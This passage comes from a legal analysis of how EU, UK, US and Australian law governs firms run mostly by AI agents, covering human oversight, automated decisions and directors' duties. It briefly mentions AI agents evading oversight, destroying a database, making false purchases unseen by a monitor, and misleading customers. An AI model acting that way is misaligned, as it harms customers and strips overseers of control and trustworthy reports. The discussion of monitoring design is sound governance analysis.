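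Article 82 of the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 231/2013 lists four situations in which a manager is a letter-box. In the first, the manager no longer has the expertise and resources to supervise the delegated tasks. In the second, it can no longer take the key decisions that belong to senior management. In the third, it has lost its contractual rights to inspect and instruct its delegates, or cannot use those rights in practice. In the fourth, it delegates substantially more investment management than it does itself.

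A firm with two directors and 400 AI agents seems to fit this description, especially if the directors cannot follow what the agents are doing. But Article 20 concerns delegation to third parties, and an AI agent is not a third party. If the fund manager runs the software on its own account, the natural reading is that the manager is doing the work itself and has delegated nothing.

The legal requirements depend on whether an outside company operates the AI agents. If a fund manager in Luxembourg hires a specialist firm whose AI agents choose 90% of the trades in the manager's funds, the manager is delegating portfolio management. The specialist normally needs its own authorisation, and the 90% counts towards the letter-box test. If the manager instead licenses the same software and runs it itself to choose the same trades, it is using a tool, and the letter-box test probably does not apply,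 even though no human in Luxembourg watches the trades any more closely.

Contracts will often fall between these two cases. A vendor may host the AI agent, update its model and adjust its instructions while the fund manager sets the risk limits. Supervisors would then have to decide who is really managing the portfolio. A sensible test would be who can change the agent's strategy and who can stop it. If the fund manager can do neither, its claim to be using the agent as a tool is weak.

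A supervisor could also argue that the rule is meant to ensure that a licensed manager is able to manage. That argument has some force, but Article 18 of the same directive is a safer basis. It requires managers to use adequate and appropriate "human and technical resources" at all times, whether or not they delegate. A supervisor could therefore find that two people are too few even if the technical resources are excellent.

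The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) set a precedent for a numerical staffing threshold in 2017, when fund managers were preparing to move from London to the EU. In an opinion on how much substance these firms should have, it told national supervisors to scrutinise more closely any firm with fewer than three full-time-equivalent local staff for managing portfolios, managing risk and monitoring delegates, even if its business was small and simple. The figure was guidance, and ESMA had in mind firms that delegated to people abroad, but it shows that supervisors were prepared to treat the legal minimum of two people as a starting point.

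### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how firms of any legal form use AI. Its main rules on human oversight cover "high-risk" systems. These are either safety-related parts of certain products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, context and level of autonomy.

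Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. For example, at an online lender in Dublin with three staff, whose AI agents decide 5,000 loan applications a day, an overseer would need to know enough about lending to recognise a bad refusal, and enough about the software to know where it tends to fail. The overseer would also need the authority to reverse a refusal or suspend an AI agent without first asking a sales director whose bonus depends on the number of loans.

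Support may prove the most demanding of these conditions. The Act does not say how many overseers a deployer needs, and it does not require a human to approve each decision, so the lender's staff may act as observers. But an overseer who also handles marketing and payroll, and has an hour a day left for 5,000 decisions, could reasonably say they lack the necessary support. A court or regulator could interpret "support" to require more staff, better sampling tools or fewer decisions, though none has yet had occasion to do so.

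Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's approach to oversight appears ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. The power to stop a system, for example, would not have saved the PocketOS database, because the deletion took seconds. Effective oversight of fast, irreversible actions has to come earlier, through limits on what the AI agent can do. Nannini and colleagues similarly argue for restricting an AI agent's permissions outside the language model, so that the restriction does not depend on the model following instructions. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for reaching its goals, could lead an AI agent to evade oversight.

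The EU AI Act specifies how many people are required only in Article 14(5). If a high-risk system for remote biometric identification matches someone's face to a name, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent natural persons have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

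Unlike the rules in the table, which apply to the firm, this two-person rule applies to each identification. Suppose that a venue lawfully uses such a system to look for people it has banned, that the system produces 300 matches a day, and that each check takes a minute. Two checks per match would take ten hours of human work a day, and if the matches double, so does the work. The rule shows that EU law can require human work in proportion to volume when legislators consider an error serious enough, though in an ordinary business this would remove most of the savings from automation.

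### When the high-risk duties apply, and who escapes them

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date. Articles 14 and 26 will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to systems covered by Annex I from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the change as a general pause, because other parts of the Act still apply.

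The delay was largely for practical reasons. Technical standards are supposed to set out how companies can meet the Act's requirements, and a system that follows them is presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then, and that the one on human oversight was still in development. Nannini and colleagues found in April 2026 that the EU's AI Office had not published guidance specifically on AI agents either.

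If a provider lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk duties apply to it only after a significant change to its design. The same rule covers later units of the same type and model. The Dublin lender could therefore deploy a credit-scoring agent in November 2027 and go on using it without the Act's oversight duties, as long as its design did not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

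That condition is hard to apply to AI agents. Their suppliers often replace the underlying model, add tools or change the instructions, and it is unclear which changes would count as significant. A firm that upgrades regularly will probably lose the exemption sooner than one that keeps an old system, which gives firms a reason not to upgrade. An agent's behaviour can also change without a planned upgrade, for example as it accumulates memory. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

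Many agent-run businesses will fall outside the high-risk rules, because the rules depend on what the AI agent does, not on how much of the firm it runs. In Nannini and colleagues' taxonomy, an AI agent that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness is high-risk, while one that answers customers, writes code, runs an advertising campaign or pays invoices normally is not. Annex III does not list investment advice either, so most of the imaginary broker-dealer's work would be outside it even if the firm moved to Frankfurt, where MiFID II would apply instead.

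When Mona, the AI agent at the café Andon Labs runs in Stockholm, orders eggs, the high-risk rules don't apply. But if Mona selects applicants, allocates shifts according to workers' behaviour or evaluates their performance, that use is likely to be high-risk from December 2027, subject to the exemption for older systems. Because the employment rules protect workers from AI managers, they have the least effect on the firms that have replaced the most workers, and a business with no employees would fall outside this category completely.

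The Omnibus also narrowed the product route. Being part of a regulated product does not by itself make an AI system a safety component. Software whose only purpose is to improve efficiency, automate a process or assist the user does not perform a safety function, although it may still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. An AI agent that schedules factory production would usually be outside the rules, while one that decides when to shut down a machine to protect its operator could be inside.

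One duty about people applies to all providers and deployers. Article 4 originally required them to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", the knowledge needed to use AI sensibly. Since the Omnibus, they need only take measures to support its development, and the European Union states that they do not have to guarantee any individual's level. A low-risk agent-run firm must therefore help its few people learn about AI, but this duty does not require it to have them supervise its agents.

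### Human intervention under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to many decisions that the AI Act will not reach until December 2027. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a loan or dismissing a worker would usually qualify, but recommending a film would not.

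There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When a firm relies on contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards. In November 2025, the Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use.

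A firm cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve". European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea in 2023 in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. In San Francisco, people at Andon Labs reviewed Luna's recommendation before they dismissed the shop worker. If this happened in Stockholm, they would need to show that they might have decided otherwise.

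Splitting the decision between two companies does not always avoid Article 22 either. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. A company whose AI agent only "recommends" may therefore come under Article 22 if its customers rely heavily on the recommendation.

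The amount of human work depends on how many applicants ask for a human review. Suppose the Dublin lender relies on the contract exception and refuses 1,000 of its 5,000 applications a day. If 2% of those refused ask for a review, it has 20 cases. At 20 minutes each, they take almost seven hours, roughly one person's working day. If 10% ask, the lender needs five reviewers. It cannot lawfully keep the number low by making the right hard to find, because the GDPR requires it to tell applicants about automated decisions and to make their rights easy to exercise.

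Review on request also misses errors that the people affected do not notice. An applicant whom the AI agent charges slightly too much, or refuses for a plausible-sounding reason, may never ask for a human. The AI Act's overseers are supposed to look for patterns of such errors across all the decisions, so the two rules would complement each other at a lender subject to both.

The UK moved away from the EU text when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law, with effect from February 2026. Firms may now make significant decisions by automated means more freely, except where they use sensitive information such as health data. They must still tell people about the decision and offer human intervention and a way to contest it. The new test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision, which would be hard to show if a person released one every four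 seconds.

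## What must directors and officers do to oversee work done by AI agents?

Delaware law lets a sole director sign a few consents and leave the rest of the business to AI agents, but a director who does nothing more will probably breach the duty of oversight. Liability in Delaware requires bad faith, but carelessness is enough in the UK and Australia.

### Two ways to breach the duty in Delaware

Delaware lawyers call an oversight claim a *Caremark* claim, after a 1996 case about a health-care company that paid about $250 million over allegations that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. A plaintiff must show either that the directors made no good-faith attempt to set up a system that would report to them on legal compliance and other central risks, or that they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it or ignored its warnings, known as red flags. Chancellor William Allen, who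 decided the case, called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment.

In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court based the duty on loyalty rather than care. A claimant must therefore prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job, not just that they did it badly. But a director who loses has less protection, because the charter clauses that commonly shield directors from paying for carelessness do not cover disloyalty, as Meson explains in an article tracing these cases. The directors in *Stone* won. Their bank had paid $50 million because employees failed to report suspicious transactions, but it had a reasonable reporting programme, and that programme's failure did not prove bad faith.

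An oversight claim belongs to the company, so shareholders must normally ask the board to bring it. They can skip that step if at least half the directors could not consider the request impartially, for example because they face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. Judges decide most oversight cases at this stage, before any witness has testified.

A breach is easiest to prove when a director has done nothing at all. In *ATR-Kim Eng v. Araneta* (2006), two directors of a private company did nothing while its majority owner, who employed them both, moved its main businesses to his family. After a trial, the court held them liable along with him because they had never tried to act as directors. The comparison is loose because an AI agent is not a dishonest owner, but a sole director who approves whatever an agent proposes and asks for no reports would also find it hard to show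 that they had tried to do the job.

### What Blue Bell's board lacked

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the first ground easier to plead. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream. In early 2015, tests found bacteria above legal limits, and the contamination spread to its products within weeks, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Three customers died of listeria. A shareholder, Jack Marchand, sued the directors, and the Delaware Supreme Court revived his claim after a lower court dismissed it.

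According to the complaint, Blue Bell's board had no committee responsible for food safety, no regular schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to pass on bad test results. Managers had received such results, but the board heard mainly good news. The company replied that it followed food regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The court did not accept this as a substitute for a board-level system. Because Blue Bell sold only ice cream, food safety was "mission critical", and the directors had to make some effort to monitor it themselves.

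The case went to trial in February 2026, and the evidence conflicted. Blue Bell's former chief executive testified that the company's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports and that the board met monthly (Kay, *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices*, 2026). Two days later, a vice president testified that the company had found possible listeria in 2011 and that the chief executive at the time had stopped further testing and distributed the products (Kay, *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing*, 2026). The trial ended in March. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a result in the directors' favour as highly probable, but the court appears not to have issued a judgment by December.

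### Boeing's board, before and after

Shareholders have brought two oversight cases against Boeing's board, with opposite results. The first followed the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular reports on it. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let the claim proceed, and the parties settled for $237.5 million and reforms that included a safety committee.

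In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet because workers had not put back four bolts. Shareholders sued again, and on 13 August 2026 the judge dismissed their claim in *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026). By then the board was discussing safety at every meeting, and the new committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The claimants had searched the resulting reports for ignored warnings, but the judge found that the board was attentive to safety. The judge held that directors are not liable merely because a general risk materialised.

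Yim, Cohen and Weiden, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, read the ruling as setting a demanding test for red flags. Under that test, a warning counts as a red flag only if it reached the directors, made the need to act clear, concerned misconduct similar to what later caused the harm, and went beyond routine business risk.

The same lawyers contrast it with *Brewer v. Turner* (2025), in which shareholders of Regions Bank alleged that its directors had taken a year and a half to end illegal practices. The directors had discussed the problem, but the court inferred that they had deliberately delayed while they looked for ways to replace the revenue, and it let the claim proceed. Directors therefore have wide freedom in how they respond to a breach of the law, but they may not choose to continue it because it is profitable.

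### Officers have the same duty in their own areas

In a 2023 ruling on McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. Shareholders had accused the company's former head of human resources of ignoring sexual harassment. An officer's duty normally covers his or her own area, and a claimant must still show bad faith. Meson argues that a general counsel cannot satisfy this duty by approving a software contract without supervising what the supplier does, and that a compliance chief cannot satisfy it by certifying that a monitoring programme exists without checking that it works.

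When three people hold every office in an agent-run firm, their areas together cover the entire business, so none of them can assume that a middle manager is watching the AI agents. They may also have less protection as officers than as directors. A Delaware charter can shield directors from paying damages for carelessness, but it cannot shield officers when the claim is brought on the company's behalf. A shareholder who could not prove that a director acted in bad faith might therefore sue that person for gross negligence as an officer.

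### Does AI change the standard?

As of 14 May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a claim for failure to oversee AI, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026), and none appears to have done so since. The Court of Chancery has dealt with a company's false claims about its AI product, but Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) describes that as a fraud case.

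Pierluigi Matera, a visiting professor at Boston University, argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that AI changes the evidence in oversight cases but not the legal standard. Directors must make a good-faith effort to test the system, supervise it and ensure that problems reach someone who can act. A court would look for this effort in board minutes, test records, periodic reviews and the names of those responsible. Directors need not understand how a model works internally or guarantee that it makes no mistakes. In *Algorithmic Oversight*, Matera adds that the richer records AI produces could help either side.

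He is probably right about the standard, since neither *Stone* nor *Marchand* depends on who does the company's work. But he is writing about public companies that use AI to help monitor their employees. In an agent-run firm, AI agents also do the work that needs monitoring, so far more of the evidence will be in their logs. A log may show when an alert reached a director and that nobody opened it for a month. Shareholders may not see that log before they sue, because a 2025 amendment largely limits their inspection rights to formal documents such as minutes and board papers.

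### The imaginary broker-dealer's board

Suppose the broker-dealer with 3 people and 400 AI agents is a Delaware corporation, the three people are its directors and officers, and outsiders own some of the shares. Its central risks are misleading customers, recommending unsuitable investments, mishandling orders and losing customers' money. AI agents do all the work that creates these risks, so their conduct is as central to the firm as food safety was to Blue Bell.

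To defeat a claim on the first ground, the directors must have made a real attempt to get information about those risks. Delaware law does not require particular reports. The table gives one reasonable set of reports, with a way to check each without relying on the AI agents that did the work.

| Report to the board | What it should contain | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Customer conversations | The number reviewed, the errors found and the worst examples | A person reads a random sample |
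| Complaints | The number, subjects, age and outcome of complaints | Customers can write to an address that a person reads |
| Orders and money | Differences between the firm's books and outside records | Statements come directly from the bank and the clearing firm that settles trades |
| Limits | Attempts by AI agents to exceed their permissions, and any human intervention | The agents cannot alter the logs |
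| Changes | New models, instructions and tools, with test results | Suppliers notify a named person |

The directors should also schedule discussions of these reports, record their decisions and require urgent matters to be reported to them between meetings. A monthly message from an AI agent saying that everything is normal would leave them in much the same position as Blue Bell's board, which heard mainly good news.

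In most companies, employees are also an important source of warnings. Boeing had a Speak Up programme for reporting safety concerns, and one of the red flags in the Regions Bank case came from a former executive. The broker-dealer has no employees below its three directors, so warnings must come from customers, the clearing firm, the bank, outside accountants, software suppliers or regulators. These outsiders see only part of the business and often learn of a problem late. The retired customer who believed her risky note was as safe as a bank deposit had no reason to complain until the note lost value.

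When someone complains, an AI agent handles the complaint. If it records the matter as resolved, the directors may never hear of it, and a complaint they have not seen is not a red flag. That protects them against a claim that they ignored red flags, but a board that left every complaint to the agents, with no route to a human, would be more exposed to a claim that it failed to set up a reporting system. The firm could set up a separate address for complaints at little cost, and ask its clearing firm and accountants to raise serious concerns directly with a named director.

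If her complaint does reach the directors on Monday, how they respond matters more than whether the response succeeds. If they suspended the AI agent, searched its past conversations and repaid the customers it misled, but overlooked a second agent making the same claim, that would probably count as a flawed but honest effort. If they left the first agent running for six weeks because the note paid a good commission, the case would look more like Regions Bank. They would also struggle to justify the delay, since they can suspend an AI agent in minutes, while Boeing had to train and supervise a workforce of more than 150,000.

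### When AI agents do the monitoring

Three people cannot read 20,000 conversations a day, so the broker-dealer will probably use other AI agents to look for problems. The *Caremark* cases do not forbid this. Matera argues that if a monitoring agent misses a false statement, the lack of an alert does not by itself prove bad faith, because directors cannot consciously ignore a warning that never appeared.

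Directors might, however, knowingly ignore signs that the monitor is failing. Matera's examples include declining performance, alert rates that stay oddly stable, and results that conflict with regulators' inquiries or whistleblowers' complaints. Suppose the monitoring agent flagged 30 conversations a day in March but only two a day in September, while complaints to the regulator doubled. The fall may have an innocent explanation, but directors who saw both figures and asked no questions would give a claimant evidence of conscious disregard.

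Matera cites two cases for this point, and the first Boeing ruling supports him better than *Stone*, where the directors won even though their monitoring programme had failed. The cases differ in whether the directors knew their monitoring was failing. A court may therefore treat an unexplained drop in alerts as a reason for inquiry but not as a red flag on its own, especially after the 2026 Boeing decision.

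A board can reduce the risk by testing the monitor. It could have someone insert ten false statements into test conversations each week and report how many the monitor caught. It could also use a different model for the monitor than for the agent, since two copies of the same model may miss the same errors. Some evidence should come from outside the system. In the Fortune trial, a monitor that read only the records kept by Vendo, the AI agent, would have missed Vendo's false purchases.

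### May directors rely on an AI agent's report?

Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information from its officers, employees or board committees. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from any "other person", if the company selected that person with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the subject is within the person's expertise. An AI agent is not an officer, an employee or a person, so its report does not fit easily into any of these categories.

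*Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026), a guide from the law firm Goodwin, advises directors to test raw AI output and treat it as one input among several. According to the guide, this output lacks the safeguards behind human advice and corporate records. Directors can question human advisers, whose duties and professional reputations give them a reason to be careful. Corporate records are more reliable because they come from a system of internal controls.

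That distinction is harder to draw when AI agents keep the firm's accounts. A ledger is still a corporate record if software maintains it, and Delaware allows companies to keep records in databases. A director could reasonably claim protection for relying on a cash balance that someone regularly checks against the bank's statement. The claim would be much weaker for an AI agent's written assurance that customers understand the risks of a note. A human officer could review the assurance and present it to the board as his or her own report, which would bring it within the section's wording. But a director who knew the officer had merely forwarded it might not be relying on it in good faith. A sole director who is also the only officer has nobody else to rely on.

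Whether the law protects directors who rely on an AI agent will rarely decide an oversight claim, because a director who relied on the agent honestly and sensibly did not act in bad faith anyway. The question matters more for dividends. Delaware directors can be personally liable for negligently approving an unlawful dividend, and the company's charter cannot exempt them. Their main protection is a similar rule on reliance. If an AI agent overstates the company's surplus by $2 million and the board distributes that money, the directors may have to repay it unless they can show that the rule covers their reliance on the agent's figures.

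### Carelessness is enough in the UK

Section 174 of the UK's Companies Act requires directors to use reasonable care, skill and diligence. A court compares the director with a reasonably diligent person who has the knowledge and skill expected in that role, plus any extra knowledge the director has. A director of an agent-run firm therefore cannot use ignorance of software as a defence, and one who trained as an engineer must use that training. The company cannot exempt directors from liability for negligence, but it can buy them insurance.

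The leading case on delegation, *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999), arose from the collapse of Barings Bank after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost more than £800 million in unauthorised trades and hid the losses. The court disqualified three of the group's directors from managing companies. It accepted that directors may delegate work and place reasonable trust in people's competence and integrity, but said they must still supervise the work and know enough about the business to do so. The supervision required depends on the facts, including the director's role.

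Leeson controlled both the trading and the office that recorded it. An internal audit had recommended separating the two jobs, and he reported remarkably high profits from trading that was supposed to involve little risk. An agent-run firm can repeat this mistake by letting one AI system place orders, record them and report the results. Directors who accepted reports of high profits from such a system without asking how it earned them would be in a weak position under *Barings*, even if they honestly believed the reports. In Delaware, that honest belief would probably defeat an oversight claim.

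### Australia's rules on delegation and reliance

Australia also requires reasonable care, and its statute deals with delegation in more detail. *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a lecture by Andrew Bell, Chief Justice of New South Wales, examined how these rules apply to AI. The views in the lecture do not bind any court.

Section 198D of the Corporations Act lets directors delegate their powers to a committee, a director, an employee or "any other person". Bell concludes that they cannot delegate to AI, because it is not a person. Under section 190, directors are responsible for what a delegate does unless they believed, on reasonable grounds, that the delegate would comply with directors' duties and was reliable and competent. They must also have acted in good faith and made proper inquiries where needed. Directors can use this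 defence for a human delegate but not for an AI agent that exercises the board's powers directly.

If the board delegates to a human manager who uses AI, Bell thinks the directors may have to justify trusting that manager's use of it. He also asks whether the delegation becomes improper if the manager simply hands the task to AI. An employee who only forwards instructions to 400 AI agents would raise that question.

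Under section 189, a court presumes that a director's reliance on information or advice was reasonable if it came from a suitable employee, expert, fellow director or committee, and if the director relied on it in good faith after assessing it independently. The list does not include AI agents. Bell doubts that directors can independently assess an agent's advice, even when a human expert passes it on, if nobody can discover the data or reasoning behind it. He suggests that boards require managers to disclose when they used AI in a board report, how they used it and what they verified.

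Losing these protections does not make a director liable. A claimant must still prove a lack of reasonable care, and a director who tested an AI agent thoroughly may have taken enough care. But Australia's companies regulator can bring the case itself, which matters for small firms because directors can be liable even if they own the whole company. It did so against Emmanuel and Julie Cassimatis, the only directors and shareholders of Storm Financial, which gave standardised investment advice that was unsuitable for some customers who were retired or close to retirement. Each received a fine of A$70,000 and a seven-year ban from managing companies, and an appeal court upheld the finding of liability in 2020.

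### Too many oversight claims, or too few successes?

Some critics think Delaware's oversight claims have grown too large. Yehonatan Shiman makes that complaint in the title of *How Caremark Has Become Oversized*, a September 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Companies can also move to other states. Mayer Brown partner Frank Favia, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability*, thinks a ruling for Blue Bell's directors could give Delaware's court an edge over those in Nevada and Texas, and a ruling for shareholders could do the opposite.

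Others object that the claims almost never succeed. Meta's shareholders sought at least $7 billion from its leaders over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, but the parties settled in July 2025, one day into the trial. Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) reports a settlement of $190 million, less than 3% of the amount sought. Judgments such as the one in *ATR-Kim Eng* are very rare.

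The two criticisms are compatible, because a claim can be expensive even if it is unlikely to win. Once a judge refuses to dismiss it, the directors face years of litigation and have good reason to settle. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) reports that since 2023 the court has dismissed claims against several companies' directors and allowed others to proceed. For example, Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) reported in February 2026 that claims against certain directors and officers of eXp World Holdings could proceed.

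The threat of such a suit disciplines a small agent-run firm less than it does a large public company. If the broker-dealer's three directors own all its shares, no outside shareholder can sue them on its behalf, and the misled customer has no right to bring an oversight claim. The directors are at risk mainly if the firm becomes insolvent, because a trustee can then take over its claims. This happened at Teligent, a failed drug maker. In September 2025, a Delaware court largely refused to dismiss claims that Teligent's former directors and officers had not maintained systems to oversee compliance with drug regulation, as Bonadurer explains in *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*.

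## What do financial regulators expect of the people in charge?

Directors who own all the shares in an agent-run firm face little risk of an oversight suit, but a financial regulator can bring a case without a shareholder. The FCA examines whether a named person took reasonable steps to prevent a breach. FINRA lists what a firm's supervisory system must contain and examines whether the firm designed it reasonably. Both regulators apply their existing rules to AI agents instead of writing new ones.

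### Named managers in the UK

The UK's Senior Managers Regime has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other authorised financial firms since December 2019. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or saying that decisions were collective. The regime therefore assigns responsibility for each main part of a firm's business to an individual before anything goes wrong.

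It does this through a list of posts called senior management functions, such as chief executive, executive director, chair and head of compliance. The regulator must normally approve a person before they take one of these posts. The firm's application must include a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business the candidate will answer for. In a small firm, one person can hold several posts. Banks and the largest other firms must fill additional posts, such as chief of operations, and draw up a map showing how everyone's responsibilities fit together.

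The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) treats its existing rules on senior managers' accountability as relevant to the safe use of AI, and there is no separate senior manager post for AI. In a large bank, the chief of operations is usually responsible for technology. A small firm has no chief of operations, so the manager who runs each part of the business is responsible for the AI agents working in it.

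Section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 sets out the "duty of responsibility". It lets the FCA fine a senior manager, restrict their approval or publicly censure them. The FCA must prove that the firm broke a regulatory requirement, that the manager was responsible at the time for the activity involved, and that they did not take the steps a person in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or end the breach. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped that plan in 2016. Managers must also follow personal conduct rules, which the FCA can enforce even when the firm has broken no rule.

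### Reasonable steps

Under the FCA's penalties manual, the regulator compares the manager with a competent person in the same post at the same time and does not judge with hindsight. It considers factors including what the manager knew or should have known, whether they weighed that information carefully, and how promptly they dealt with suspected breaches. It also considers the firm's controls and reporting lines, and the size and complexity of its business.

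The part on delegation fits AI agents badly. The FCA asks whether the manager chose an appropriate person, with enough competence, knowledge and seniority, and oversaw that person's work effectively. Read literally, this test does not cover software that the firm runs itself, and neither does the letter-box rule. The FCA could still apply the test by analogy and ask how the manager knew that the AI agent was competent. Either way, the manager would need test results, limits on what the AI agent could do, and evidence that someone monitored it.

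Relying on a supplier's word is risky. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks alongside the FCA, fined Carlos Abarca, TSB Bank's former chief information officer, over a failed move to a new computer system. He had not made sure the bank got enough assurance that its main supplier was ready. A manager who accepts a vendor's statement that its AI agent is safe for retail customers would make a similar mistake.

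HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* raises the question of whether a manager need only grasp a tool's general premise and features, without a deeper awareness of the more complex ones. The FCA's handbook partly answers this. The FCA accepts that a senior manager is unlikely to be an expert in every aspect of a complex business, but expects him or her to understand its risks and to test explanations that seem implausible. For AI agents, this probably means that a sales director need not know how a language model works internally, but should know that it can state falsehoods fluently, which products it describes worst and how quickly she can switch it off.

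Below the senior managers, firms must certify each year that staff in certain roles, such as investment advisers, are fit and proper to do their jobs. A firm that replaces 50 advisers with AI agents no longer makes those 50 assessments, and the certification rules require nothing in their place. People who approve a trading algorithm or monitor its compliance must be certified, but the rules have no equivalent for software that advises customers, so more depends on the senior manager's own precautions.

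### Where the Mills Review found strain

Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the FCA, drew on 140 written submissions for *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the FCA published on 6 July 2026. The review assesses how well the Senior Managers Regime copes with each of the five human roles on the autonomy spectrum. The regime works well when people are operators, collaborators or consultants, although consultants may need to challenge the AI's recommendations. When people are approvers, accountability stays clear but oversight becomes harder. When they are observers, the regime reaches a "pressure point", because firms will probably find it difficult to show that humans had meaningful control.

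The Review's table identifies a pressure point only for observers, but the text beside it warns that, without guidance, one could also emerge for approvers. The text is probably more accurate, because Mills also notes that human oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or trust the model too readily.

According to the Review, the regulator might be unable to tell who was really responsible for an outcome, or the responsible person might be unable to exercise meaningful control. Agent-run firms largely avoid the first problem, since the FCA could quickly identify the responsible manager among three people. The second problem is much worse for them, because a manager with no staff must investigate a strange pattern of loan refusals alone or ask another AI agent to do so, while a bank's head of lending can send a team.

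Mills expects technology to make it somewhat easier for managers to take reasonable steps, because future models may be less opaque and checks before and after launch may improve. One reason he gives for keeping liability personal is that a firm racing its competitors might treat fines as a cost of growth. That argument also applies to agent-run firms, provided the named manager can slow the firm down.

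No firm that responded to the Review wanted to change the accountability model, but many were unsure how to comply as automation increased. The Review's third recommendation is that the FCA should monitor the move towards approver and observer roles and clarify how senior managers can show they have taken reasonable steps. Firms should be able to show that they monitor how their systems behave, keep testing them after launch, and detect and respond to any behaviour outside agreed bounds. Mills thinks the FCA can do all this within the existing framework. The recommendation has no deadline, unlike the one on the limits of the FCA's remit, which calls for a review within three to six months.

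### The reforms and guidance of 2026

The FCA also changed the regime in 2026, for reasons that had little to do with AI. The first changes took effect on 24 April and more followed on 10 July. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) lists the main July changes as new thresholds for "enhanced" firms, which face the heaviest requirements, more freedom in allocating certain responsibilities, and an end to separate certificates for overlapping roles. None of these alters the test of reasonable steps. But the thresholds matter to agent-run firms because they depend on measures such as revenue and assets under management. A firm could cross one without hiring anybody, and would then have more senior posts to fill.

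The Treasury has also consulted on extending the regime to appointed representatives, according to Simmons & Simmons. These are businesses that work under another firm's authorisation. Becoming one is an obvious way into finance for a start-up with two founders and a few hundred AI agents. The authorised firm currently has most of the responsibility for supervising its appointed representatives.

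In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee told the FCA to publish practical guidance on AI by the end of the year, including on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. The FCA promised examples of good and poor practice on questions such as how firms test their models and explain AI-driven decisions. It published them in *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October and updated the page on 1 December. The examples come from the FCA's supervision, its contact with industry and its testing programmes for firms.

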